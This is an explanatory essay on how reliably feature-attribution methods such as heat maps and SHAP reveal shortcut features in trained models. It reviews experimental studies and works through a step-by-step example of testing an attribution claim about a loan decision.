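In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a model that distinguished photographs of horses from those of cars. The heat map, which colours each pixel by its score, highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, so the model could have used it as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not when the model is put to use. People have since cited the case as evidence that attributions can expose shortcuts. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tests the inference behind that claim.

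They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and added a pale, translucent logo to the upper part of some of them. In the class-linked version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the logo. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it gave no information about the animal. The last version had no logos at all. For each version the researchers trained 25 small image networks, using five random splits of the photographs and five random starts for each split. They then tested every network on all three kinds of data. The scores are AUROCs, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study:

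| Logo in training | Tested on class-linked data | Tested on balanced data | Tested on data without logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

In the top row, models trained on class-linked logos did best while the link held, but their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it disappeared. They had learned to treat the logo as a sign of a dog, so they now tended to mistake cats with the logo for dogs and dogs without it for cats. The scores of models trained on balanced data did not drop in any of the tests.

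Clark and colleagues next ran five attribution methods on every test photograph, once with the logo and once without. The methods were integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, which traces the output back to the pixels with a modified gradient. For comparison, they used a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that involves no model. For each pixel, the filter adds the values of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value, so the result is zero in a flat area and large at a sharp edge.

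To compare the heat maps they calculated

relative importance = (average absolute score of a logo pixel) / (average absolute score of all pixels)

The logo covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or about 12%, so a value of 2 means the logo receives about 24% of the total importance.

If attributions reflect what a model has learned, this ratio should be clearly higher for the models that used the logo to recognise dogs. Instead, it was close to 2 for photographs with the logo and close to 1 for the same photographs without it, regardless of the training data. It was highest for the models whose training data never included the logo. The edge filter, which doesn't use a model at all, produced much the same pattern.

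The researchers then measured the share of the variation in the ratio that each factor explained (R²). The presence of the logo in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the logo had been class-linked or balanced in training explained 2% or 3%. All five methods gave the logo slightly more importance in the class-linked models. The difference is statistically solid, but someone looking at the heat maps of a single model could hardly notice it.

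The figure of 3% applies only to that comparison. Across all three kinds of training, the training data explained between 8% and 31% of the variation, mainly because the logo scored higher in models trained without it. This doesn't help a user find shortcuts, since those models had no logo shortcut. The 3% may also be somewhat too low, because the calculation seems to include photographs without a logo, where the logo's role in training should matter less. But even for photographs with the logo, the class-linked and balanced results are hard to tell apart by eye for every method except one variant of relevance propagation.

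### Bright pixels and zero baselines

The researchers also repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 1 was the darkest value and 0 the brightest. The pictures looked the same, and the models learned them equally well. But with gradient SHAP and one variant of relevance propagation, the logo now lowered the relative importance of its area. The same happened with integrated gradients for models trained with logos. Deconvolution and the other variant of relevance propagation still gave the logo more importance, as the edge filter did.

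A baseline of zero probably explains part of this, since integrated gradients tends to give low scores to pixels with values close to the baseline. A pale logo has high values on the usual scale and values close to zero on the reversed one. A user who did not know this would see the logo's importance change without realising that the cause was a convention for storing images.

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and in the class-linked version they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. Models trained on this version scored 0.97 when the link held but only 0.64 on balanced data, so they relied heavily on lightness. Four of the five explanation methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the model had been trained.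 The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, and only for the models that had learned the link, as a useful method should. It did not do this in the logo experiment.

### What is left of the horse example

The value of a highlighted watermark as evidence depends on how often the method would highlight it anyway. In terms of odds,

odds of reliance after seeing the map = odds before × P(highlighted, if the model relies on it) / P(highlighted, if it does not)

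If the map highlights the watermark equally often in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the map doesn't change the odds. In Clark and colleagues' results, the fraction is close to 1 for their models and methods.

These results do not show that the horse model ignored its watermark. It may well have relied on it, since the mark was linked to the class, and the dog models whose watermark was linked to the class certainly learned to use theirs. The map was also somewhat useful because it led people to notice the watermark and find that it was unevenly distributed. But an edge filter could have drawn attention to the same spot, and the uneven distribution is a fact about the data, not the model. Showing that the model relied on the watermark requires evidence other than the highlighting.

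Clark and colleagues suspect that other apparent successes have the same weakness. Brain lesions stand out from the surrounding tissue in many scans, and the important objects in old video games stand out from a plain background. A method that tends to highlight conspicuous things will mark them correctly even if it reveals little about the model.

The experiment has several limits. The researchers took the absolute values of the scores, so a logo that counts towards "dog" looks the same as one that counts against it. Signed scores might have separated the models better. The researchers kept each method's default settings, partly to match the 2019 work, although others have proposed tuning them. They used one standard type of network and ordinary photographs, so the results may differ for other networks or for scans. They also did not control the cats and dogs, which may have received higher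 scores than the logo in some pictures.

The scores can also be read more generously. Models trained without logos did somewhat worse when logos appeared, falling from 0.90 to as low as 0.85. The logo therefore affected their output, so a method that highlighted it was not entirely wrong. Models trained on balanced data may have used the logo as a suppressor, subtracting it to recover the animal underneath. Even so, the class-linked models depended on the logo far more than the others, and the scores barely reflected the difference.

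### Leaving the model no other clue

Clark and colleagues' class-linked models could use the animal as well as the logo, so no one can say exactly how much importance the logo deserved. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) had already avoided that uncertainty with a different design in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They took photographs of bird species that a network easily confuses and gave each one a new label at random. They then altered every picture with the positive label by adding a watermark, blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue or adding noise to its pixels. Because the labels were random, the bird didn't help to predict them. A model that ignored the alteration would have less than a one in 10⁴³ chance of getting 95% of 200 test pictures right.

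A model may classify a picture as negative because the watermark is missing, and the correct explanation is then the empty spot where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted importance anywhere in the region that an alteration could affect, even in unaltered pictures.

They trained 100 models, 70 of which passed 95% accuracy. For those 70, nearly all the importance should have fallen inside the region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of the importance on average in regions that covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would have placed 40% there. SHAP therefore gave real information about what these models used, but it assigned almost a third of the importance to parts of the picture that could not have helped.

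The researchers also tracked the models through training. As accuracy rises, a model must be relying more on the alteration, so the region's share of importance should rise too. The share rose reliably only for SHAP with watermarks. For the other combinations, the trend was weak or noisy.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The models exceeded 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using these words. The researchers then examined the models' attention weights, which set how much each word counts in the model's summary of the text and which people often read as explanations. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

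Rationale models, which first select some of the words and then make a prediction from those words alone, did much better. With one exception, they picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when the researchers randomized the articles in one half of each review, so that only those in the other half matched the label, some models also selected randomized articles, and a reader would naturally conclude that those mattered too.

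Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before applying it to a real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. This is sensible, but it tests only whether the method misses features the model uses. Clark and colleagues' models show that developers also need to test the method on a model that does not use the feature.

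### False alarms on sound models

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports some of the most encouraging results. The researchers trained a model on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model could classify 97% of empty backgrounds, so it had clearly learned the link. The researchers then compared the heat maps of 15 methods with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. On a more lenient comparison, which they also made, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. They concluded that the methods can detect a background shortcut.

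The lenient comparison is very lenient, however, because its target is the ideal map weighted by the method's own output for the background without an animal. A high score therefore partly reflects how similarly the method treats the background in both pictures. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the ideal map itself, and two scored below 0.08. Zhou and colleagues also question the ideal map, because they found that a model trained on the same data could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both. Some importance on the animal might therefore have been correct.

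Two years later, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a direct test for false alarms. In one task, a model estimated children's age group from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto all the X-rays from the youngest group. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they took untagged images that it had assigned to another class and counted how often adding the tag switched the prediction to the linked class. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" only if it happened less than 10% of the time for every class and every planted signal they tried.

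They then gave both kinds of model pictures with the tag and measured how closely each heat map resembled one that blamed the tag alone. In the table, the number before the slash is the similarity for the model that relied on the tag, and the number after it is the similarity for the model that did not:

| Method | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
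| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On dog breeds, guided backpropagation, another method that modifies the gradient, reached 0.88 for the faulty model, which counts as high similarity, but it also reached 0.81 for a model that didn't rely on the tag. With plain gradients on the same task, the maps highlighted the tag slightly more for the sound model than for the faulty one. The gaps are larger for bone age, up to 0.21 for integrated gradients, so the maps do contain some information about reliance. A user with only one model to inspect would struggle to extract it, because a score of 0.6 could come from a faulty model or a sound one.

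These results agree with Clark and colleagues', although the networks and tasks were different and the planted signal was a tag instead of a translucent logo. In both studies, explanation methods assigned importance to a conspicuous mark whether or not the model relied on it.

### Signals that a heat map can't display

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study also included stripes and a blurred background. The results for stripes were similar to those for the tag. The attribution methods did poorly at showing that the model relied on the blur, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. The study also tested TCAV, which scores how strongly the model's prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples. TCAV did poorly with blur too, but it detected the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms than the attribution methods.

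Attribution methods also have difficulty showing that a model relied on the absence of a signal. Zhou and colleagues found that attributions often identified a watermark's region better when the watermark was present than when it was missing, even though the model depended on that region in both cases. Users could easily be misled about the reasons for negative predictions. When the researchers varied the strength of an alteration, only SHAP with watermarks improved consistently as the alteration became more visible.

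In text, a pattern may have no specific location. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) examines a model that reads two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. Such models often answer yes because the sentences share most of their words. In the test cases, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Highlighting important words would only mark some ordinary words, and cannot reveal that the overlap matters.

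Explanation methods had more success when the shortcut consisted of particular words. Some film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", and a model meant to judge the reviewer's opinion from the prose can use the number instead. Pezeshkpour and colleagues confirmed that their model used the ratings by inverting them, which changed 34% of the predictions. Every test review contained a rating, and integrated gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the five most important words in 78% of them, compared with 1.7% for a random choice of words.

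The methods therefore work best on signals that stand out and stay in one place. But they are also most likely to highlight these signals in models that do not use them, and a person looking through the training pictures has a fair chance of noticing such signals without the methods.

### What people find when nobody tells them where to look

An alert person might still spot a flawed model from a faint hint in a heat map. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models.

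Most people who saw the background model said the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but they mostly judged it by its wrong predictions, not the maps. The researchers note that the task may explain this, since people can often judge for themselves whether a predicted breed is right. They could not do that with an unfamiliar kind of scan.

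The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group that the model might rely on a spurious signal and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw TCAV scores, and some saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings, on the same scale of 1 to 5, were:

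| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. All three explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the influential pictures had the same effect on the sound model. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV needs someone to name the concept in advance, so people who received its scores were, in effect, also told what to suspect.

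Pezeshkpour and colleagues obtained a more hopeful result from nine graduate students who worked on language or machine learning. The researchers planted words in film reviews so that the words predicted the reviewer's opinion in the training data but not in the test data. For example, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews. Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation and a different kind of planted word. In each task, the student saw ten reviews the model had got wrong and tried to name the planted words. The students could also type in their own text and see what the model predicted.

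When the explanation consisted of the most influential training reviews, the students found the planted words with 3.7% accuracy and mostly gave up early. Accuracy was 31.6% with integrated gradients, which highlighted words in the review itself, and 47.0% with a combined method that highlighted the words responsible for each training review's influence. The students also experimented most with the combined method, querying the model 28.6 times on average, compared with 6.4 times with influential reviews alone.

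This study was small and had no group without explanations, so some of the success may be due to the students' own experiments with the model. The students also knew that something was wrong, that the cause was a link between particular words and the label, and that the ten reviews they saw were mistakes. The unwarned participants in the 2022 study had none of this information. The signals also differed, and a planted adjective is easy to name once someone has highlighted it, so the two studies can't show how much of the gap came from the warning alone.

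Adebayo and colleagues' practical advice requires even more prior knowledge. They say that to confirm a model relies on a visible signal, the user should compute attributions for pictures that contain the suspected signal, and for the class linked to it. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who can already name the signal can more simply make pairs of pictures with and without it and compare the predictions. Attributions would be most valuable for signals that nobody has thought of, but people in these experiments found those the hardest to detect.

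## How can you test whether the model really uses the pattern?

If an attribution surprises you, you can test your suspicion about the model without knowing the right answer in advance. It makes sense to check the explanation tool first, then the model, and then the training data, since there is little point in retraining a network to investigate a chance result of the tool's sampling.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give an example that can go through every step. They trained a neural network on German Credit, a public set of loan records with 988 applicants and 16 features in their version. The network confidently turned down an applicant they call Alice. According to SHAP, the three main reasons were the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Suppose a loan officer finds the credit lines surprising, because in her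 experience a customer who is already repaying several loans on time is a safe one. (Apart from the rerun of SHAP in step 2, the results for Alice from here on are hypothetical.)

### Step 1: state a claim that could fail

"The model uses credit lines" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. A better claim is that if Alice had one credit line instead of three and nothing else about her changed, the model's estimate of her default risk would fall by at least five percentage points. A smaller fall would refute this claim. The officer should choose the five-point threshold before she sees any results, based on how large an effect would matter to the bank.

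This claim concerns one model and one applicant. You would need more evidence to show that the model treats most applicants this way, and separate evidence to show that any accurate model trained on these records would do so.

Writing the claim down stops people from adjusting it afterwards to fit what they find. But a precise claim can be too narrow. If the model penalises credit lines only on long loans and Alice wants a short loan, the test will miss a pattern that affects other people.

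### Step 2: run the explanation again

When Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP a second time on the same model and the same applicant, Alice, the three main reasons were her savings, the status of her current account and her credit history. None of these was in the first list. Two lists of three features picked at random from 16 would share none about half the time, so the two runs agreed no better than random picks often do.

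The difference came from sampling. The tool filled in missing features using 100 randomly chosen applicants, a number common in SHAP's official tutorials, and a different 100 gave different scores. Hwang and colleagues found such changes in all four of their tabular datasets, even where the model was very sure of its prediction. The overall numerical distance between two sets of scores was often small even when the order of the top features had changed a good deal. Since most users read only the order, they should compare the order rather than the distance.

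For a single disputed decision, the officer can avoid sampling by calculating the Shapley values exactly. Sixteen features form 65,536 sets, and filling in the missing features from each of roughly 790 training applicants takes about 52 million predictions. That is too many for every customer but probably feasible for one. She should be more careful with shortcuts that only make the scores steadier. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, summarising the applicants as a few typical cases reduced the variation between runs, but the scores could differ sharply from those based on the full data because the summary is a different baseline.

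Repeating the explanation with other seeds, baselines and methods rules out patterns that depend on one arbitrary setting. It can't reveal a mistake that all the runs share, and methods from the same family have many mistakes in common. Suppose credit lines stay in third place when the full training data is the baseline, and LIME also ranks them among the top five.

### Step 3: explain a network that has learned nothing

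An explanation can be stable because it has little to do with what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes checking for this by running the same explanation method on a network with the same structure but random weights. If the result looks much the same, the explanation does not reflect what the trained network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test on a network that recognises photographs. The researchers replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The heat maps from plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation gave practically the same map however many layers were randomised. The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can't have learned what a handwritten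 zero looks like, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the heat map after several layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar, but the signs of the scores stopped matching the original almost at once. Anyone judging by eye would have missed the change, because each score still includes the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the outline of the picture stays visible whatever the network computes.

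Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures may explain these results. If a picture contains one digit on a black background, there is nothing else to highlight, so a faithful map of a trained network may well resemble the map of a random one. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the control on this task. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model, but they suspect that the control is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones. Their evidence is mainly example maps, which readers again have to judge by eye.

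*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the way researchers draw the random weights also matters. In its image tests, all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomised weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two reasons why a good method might do badly in the control. First, a method scores better the more its map changes, and two maps of pure noise have almost nothing in common, so a noisy method looks very sensitive to the model. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred the regions each method ranked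 highest and measured the drop in the network's output, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both in the control. The researchers recommend the control as a yes-or-no test of whether an explanation responds to the weights, and advise against using it to rank methods by how strongly they respond.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the control to other kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

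In place of a salmon, the paper uses BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and recorded its internal activity. Some patterns of activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity, also predicted the reviewer's opinion better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about films or English.

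Correcting for the number of tests would remove the individual correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can presumably still detect traces of words such as "awful".

The paper sorts failures of this kind into four groups:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the seed, the sample or the settings, or comes from many uncorrected tests.
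- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the system badly, like a straight line drawn through a curve.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a probe finds that information about a concept is present, and someone reports that the network computes the concept.

Random BERT involves both estimation error and a mismatched claim. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because measuring the same thing more precisely cannot show which of several equally well-fitting explanations is right.

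To deal with dead salmons, the paper turns the control into a statistical test. Choose a score for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculate it for the trained network and for B random ones. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. With 100 it is about 0.01.

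This test weakened several findings that had seemed strong. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random networks. On parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

A third experiment used place names and a small language model, Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the model's learned word representations and randomised the layers above them. A probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude using the word representations alone, and still about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

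These results don't show that the trained BERT lacks information about sentiment. The comparison with random networks discounts information that was already in the words, which a comparison with guessing would include. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers, so a more sensitive test might still find a difference. The paper calls the control a low bar and reports that similar artefacts affect sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into separate features.

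For loan data, the control helps rule out an artefact in which even random coefficients tend to give high scores to whatever is unusual about an applicant, because a linear model's scores grow with distance from the mean. If few applicants have three credit lines, random networks will often put credit lines near the top of Alice's chart. The officer therefore calculates credit lines' share of the total absolute score. Suppose it is 18% for the bank's model and at least 18% for 2 of 99 random networks. Then p = (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, so a share this high would be unusual for an untrained network.

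Passing shows only that training affected the score, which may still misrepresent what the network does. Shuffling the credit-line column among the applicants and retraining tests the claim more directly. The retrained model is competent but cannot have learned anything real about credit lines. If the explanation still ranks them third, the original ranking was poor evidence.

### Step 4: change the input and watch the output

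The most direct test is a counterfactual edit, in which you change one feature of an input, keep the rest the same and record how the output changes. It avoids the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for attribution scores because it measures the model's output directly. When the officer changes Alice's three credit lines to one, the model's estimate of her risk falls from 78% to 70%, which is consistent with the claim from step 1. Making the same edit for every applicant with three credit lines would show whether Alice is typical.

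An edit rules out that the explanation tool invented the dependence, at least for the inputs tried. It can still mislead if the edited input makes no sense. If Alice's credit history records three loans in progress, for example, an application with one credit line contradicts itself, and the model's response may be arbitrary. Binder and colleagues point out the same weakness in tests that blur parts of a picture, and add that the measurements depend on how the picture is altered. The officer could also change the credit history to match those of real applicants with one credit line, but she would then be measuring the effect of both features together.

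An edit with no effect is harder to interpret, because a model can have two routes to the same answer. In a minimal example from the dead salmon paper, a network copies its input X (0 or 1) into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Researchers often test a component by ablating it, or switching it off, which here means setting it to 0.

| Change to the network | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
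|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| A switched off | 0 | 1 |
| B switched off | 0 | 1 |
| A and B switched off | 0 | 0 |
| A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off A changes nothing because B still carries the signal, and switching off B changes nothing because A still does. Someone who switched off the components one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, since "the network works through A" and "the network works through B" are equally simple and fit equally well. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does show that the output depends on A. The changes to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network the backup route may operate only in some situations, and finding the right changes is an unsolved problem.

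Input features can back each other up in the same way. If the bank's model flags anyone with many credit lines or high monthly repayments, and Alice has both, reducing her credit lines alone would not change the decision. The officer could edit both features at once, or take an applicant who has neither and add credit lines.

### Step 5: retrain without the feature

Altering a model's inputs can lower its accuracy simply because the new inputs are unfamiliar. Retraining the model on the altered inputs avoids this problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect by replacing a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs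 reached 63.53%, so most of the drop had occurred because the pictures were unfamiliar, not because they had lost information.

They built a benchmark for explanation methods on this result and called it ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. It works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by their attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, in the training images and the test images.
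3. Train five new networks from scratch and average their accuracy.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did much better.

ROAR can reward an attribution method that ignores the model, because the test doesn't use the original model after the attributions are computed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows this with two features, where the label always equals feature 1 and feature 2 is noise. One method correctly names whichever feature a given model relies on, which is sometimes feature 2. Another ignores the model and always names feature 1. Removing feature 1 always ruins the retrained model's accuracy, so ROAR gives the second method the better score.

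Something similar happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the heat maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. With a blurred map, the removed pixels form larger patches, which are harder for a new network to do without. On photographs of birds, networks retrained on images missing half their pixels reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle.

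Retraining is simple for a single feature in a table, but it tests something different from step 4. Suppose the bank trains a new model on the other 15 features and accuracy stays at 75%. The bank could then drop credit lines without losing accuracy, but the old model may still have used them, since the new model may get the same information from the credit history. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features. If accuracy had fallen, the bank would have good evidence that credit lines contain information about repayment that no other column supplies, and the old model would very probably have been using it.

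### Step 6: retrain with nothing removed

Training involves chance, so the same data and the same program can produce different models. The existence of many models with about the same accuracy is called the Rashomon effect. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied it on three tabular and two image datasets in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one source of chance varied: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They kept the networks in each pool that performed close to the best, then compared the attributions of pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same case.

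The attributions could differ considerably even when the answers agreed. On the tabular data, new starting weights generally produced the least overlap among the top features, so someone who only reshuffles the training examples will tend to underestimate how much the explanations vary. The number of good models is also a poor guide, because new starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best, but those networks often disagreed more in their predictions.

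This step matters more for small datasets. Hwang and colleagues found that on their smaller datasets, including German Credit, retraining the model generally changed the SHAP scores more than rerunning SHAP did. On the larger ones, rerunning SHAP changed the scores more.

Repeating the edit from step 4 in every new model is a better test than comparing attributions, because differences between attributions don't prove that the models work differently. Apicella and colleagues make no such causal claim. Suppose the bank trains 50 models and keeps the 40 whose accuracy is within one point of the best. Cutting Alice's credit lines from three to one lowers her risk by at least five points in 12 of the 40 and makes less difference in the other 28.

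This doesn't refute the claim from step 1, because the model that turned Alice down does respond to her credit lines, whatever other models do. But the bank could have had an equally accurate model without this pattern, so the pattern is a weak candidate for a discovery about borrowers. Alice might also want to know how many of the 40 models would have approved her loan.

New seeds reveal only the models that this training procedure tends to find. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) instead considers all models of a given type that perform well, and finds the one that relies most on a feature and the one that relies least. If even the least reliant model depends heavily on credit lines, so does every other accurate model of that type. If that model hardly depends on them, the pattern reflects which accurate model was chosen, even if every seed the bank tried produced it.

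### Step 7: confirm on data that played no part in the search

People notice patterns that stand out, and some stand out by accident. That accident will not recur in new data, so a pattern usually looks weaker there. The bank should set some records aside before anyone looks at an explanation, and use them only after writing down a claim to test. The claim could be that cutting credit lines from three to one lowers the predicted risk by at least five points for most applicants who have three.

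Checking a pattern on held-out records helps rule out one that exists only among the applicants used to find it. But a fifth of German Credit is fewer than 200 people, and perhaps only a handful of them have three credit lines, so a real pattern could easily fail this test. The held-out records also come from the same source as the rest. If the bank lent to people with several credit lines only on unusual terms, the held-out records will contain the same distortion, and only outside data or an experiment could expose it.

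### The cost of many looks

The officer asked about one feature, but an explanation tool scores every feature, and users look for anything odd. Suppose a bank tests 60 features at a 5% threshold and none of them has a real effect. On average, 60 × 0.05 = 3 will still pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Every extra baseline, method or subgroup that somebody tries adds more tests, even if the final report mentions only one test.

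The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which will reject many real patterns too. A milder remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false patterns among those that pass. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with

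k × (permitted rate) / (number of tests)

It then accepts everything up to the last position where the p-value is within its limit. With 60 features and a permitted rate of 10%, the limits start as follows:

| Position | p-value (hypothetical) | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.0083 |

If no later p-value is within its limit, the procedure accepts three features. A plain 5% threshold would have accepted all five, and the Bonferroni correction only one. The 10% is an average over many uses of the procedure, so it doesn't mean that each accepted feature has a 90% chance of being real.

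These limits also affect the randomised-network control. With 100 random networks, no p-value can be lower than about 0.01, so a single real pattern among 60 features could never pass. The bank would need 599 random networks to get a p-value as low as the 1/600 limit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does not hold for every kind of dependence between tests, and tests of overlapping patterns in one model are likely to depend on each other. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that works under any dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is like the money held by someone who starts with $1 and bets that there is an effect. If there is no effect, the bettor ends up with at most $1 on average, so a large e-value is evidence of an effect. With 60 claims and a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, one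 claim on its own would need an e-value of at least 600, while three could pass together with at least 200 each.

Madras and colleagues studied automated searches in which one AI model looks for patterns in the behaviour of another. Without any control, the false discovery rates ranged from 40% to 95%. They then let each search use half of its queries to find patterns and tested those patterns with fresh queries. This lowered the rates to about 10%, their target, but the searches made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

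Their method works only on claims about a model's outputs, so the bank could use it to test a long list of counterfactual edits, drawing new applicants at random for each test. It does not apply to an attribution score by itself, because the score is not a claim about what the model will output.

### What a passed test is worth

How confident should someone be after a surprising pattern passes a test? As with the highlighted watermark, that depends on the odds beforehand and on how often artefacts pass too. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of the surprising patterns a tool reports are real, and that a test passes 80% of real patterns and 20% of artefacts. Out of 1,000 patterns, 100 are real and 900 are artefacts. The test passes 80 of the real ones and 180 of the artefacts, so the probability that a pattern that passed is real is

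80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

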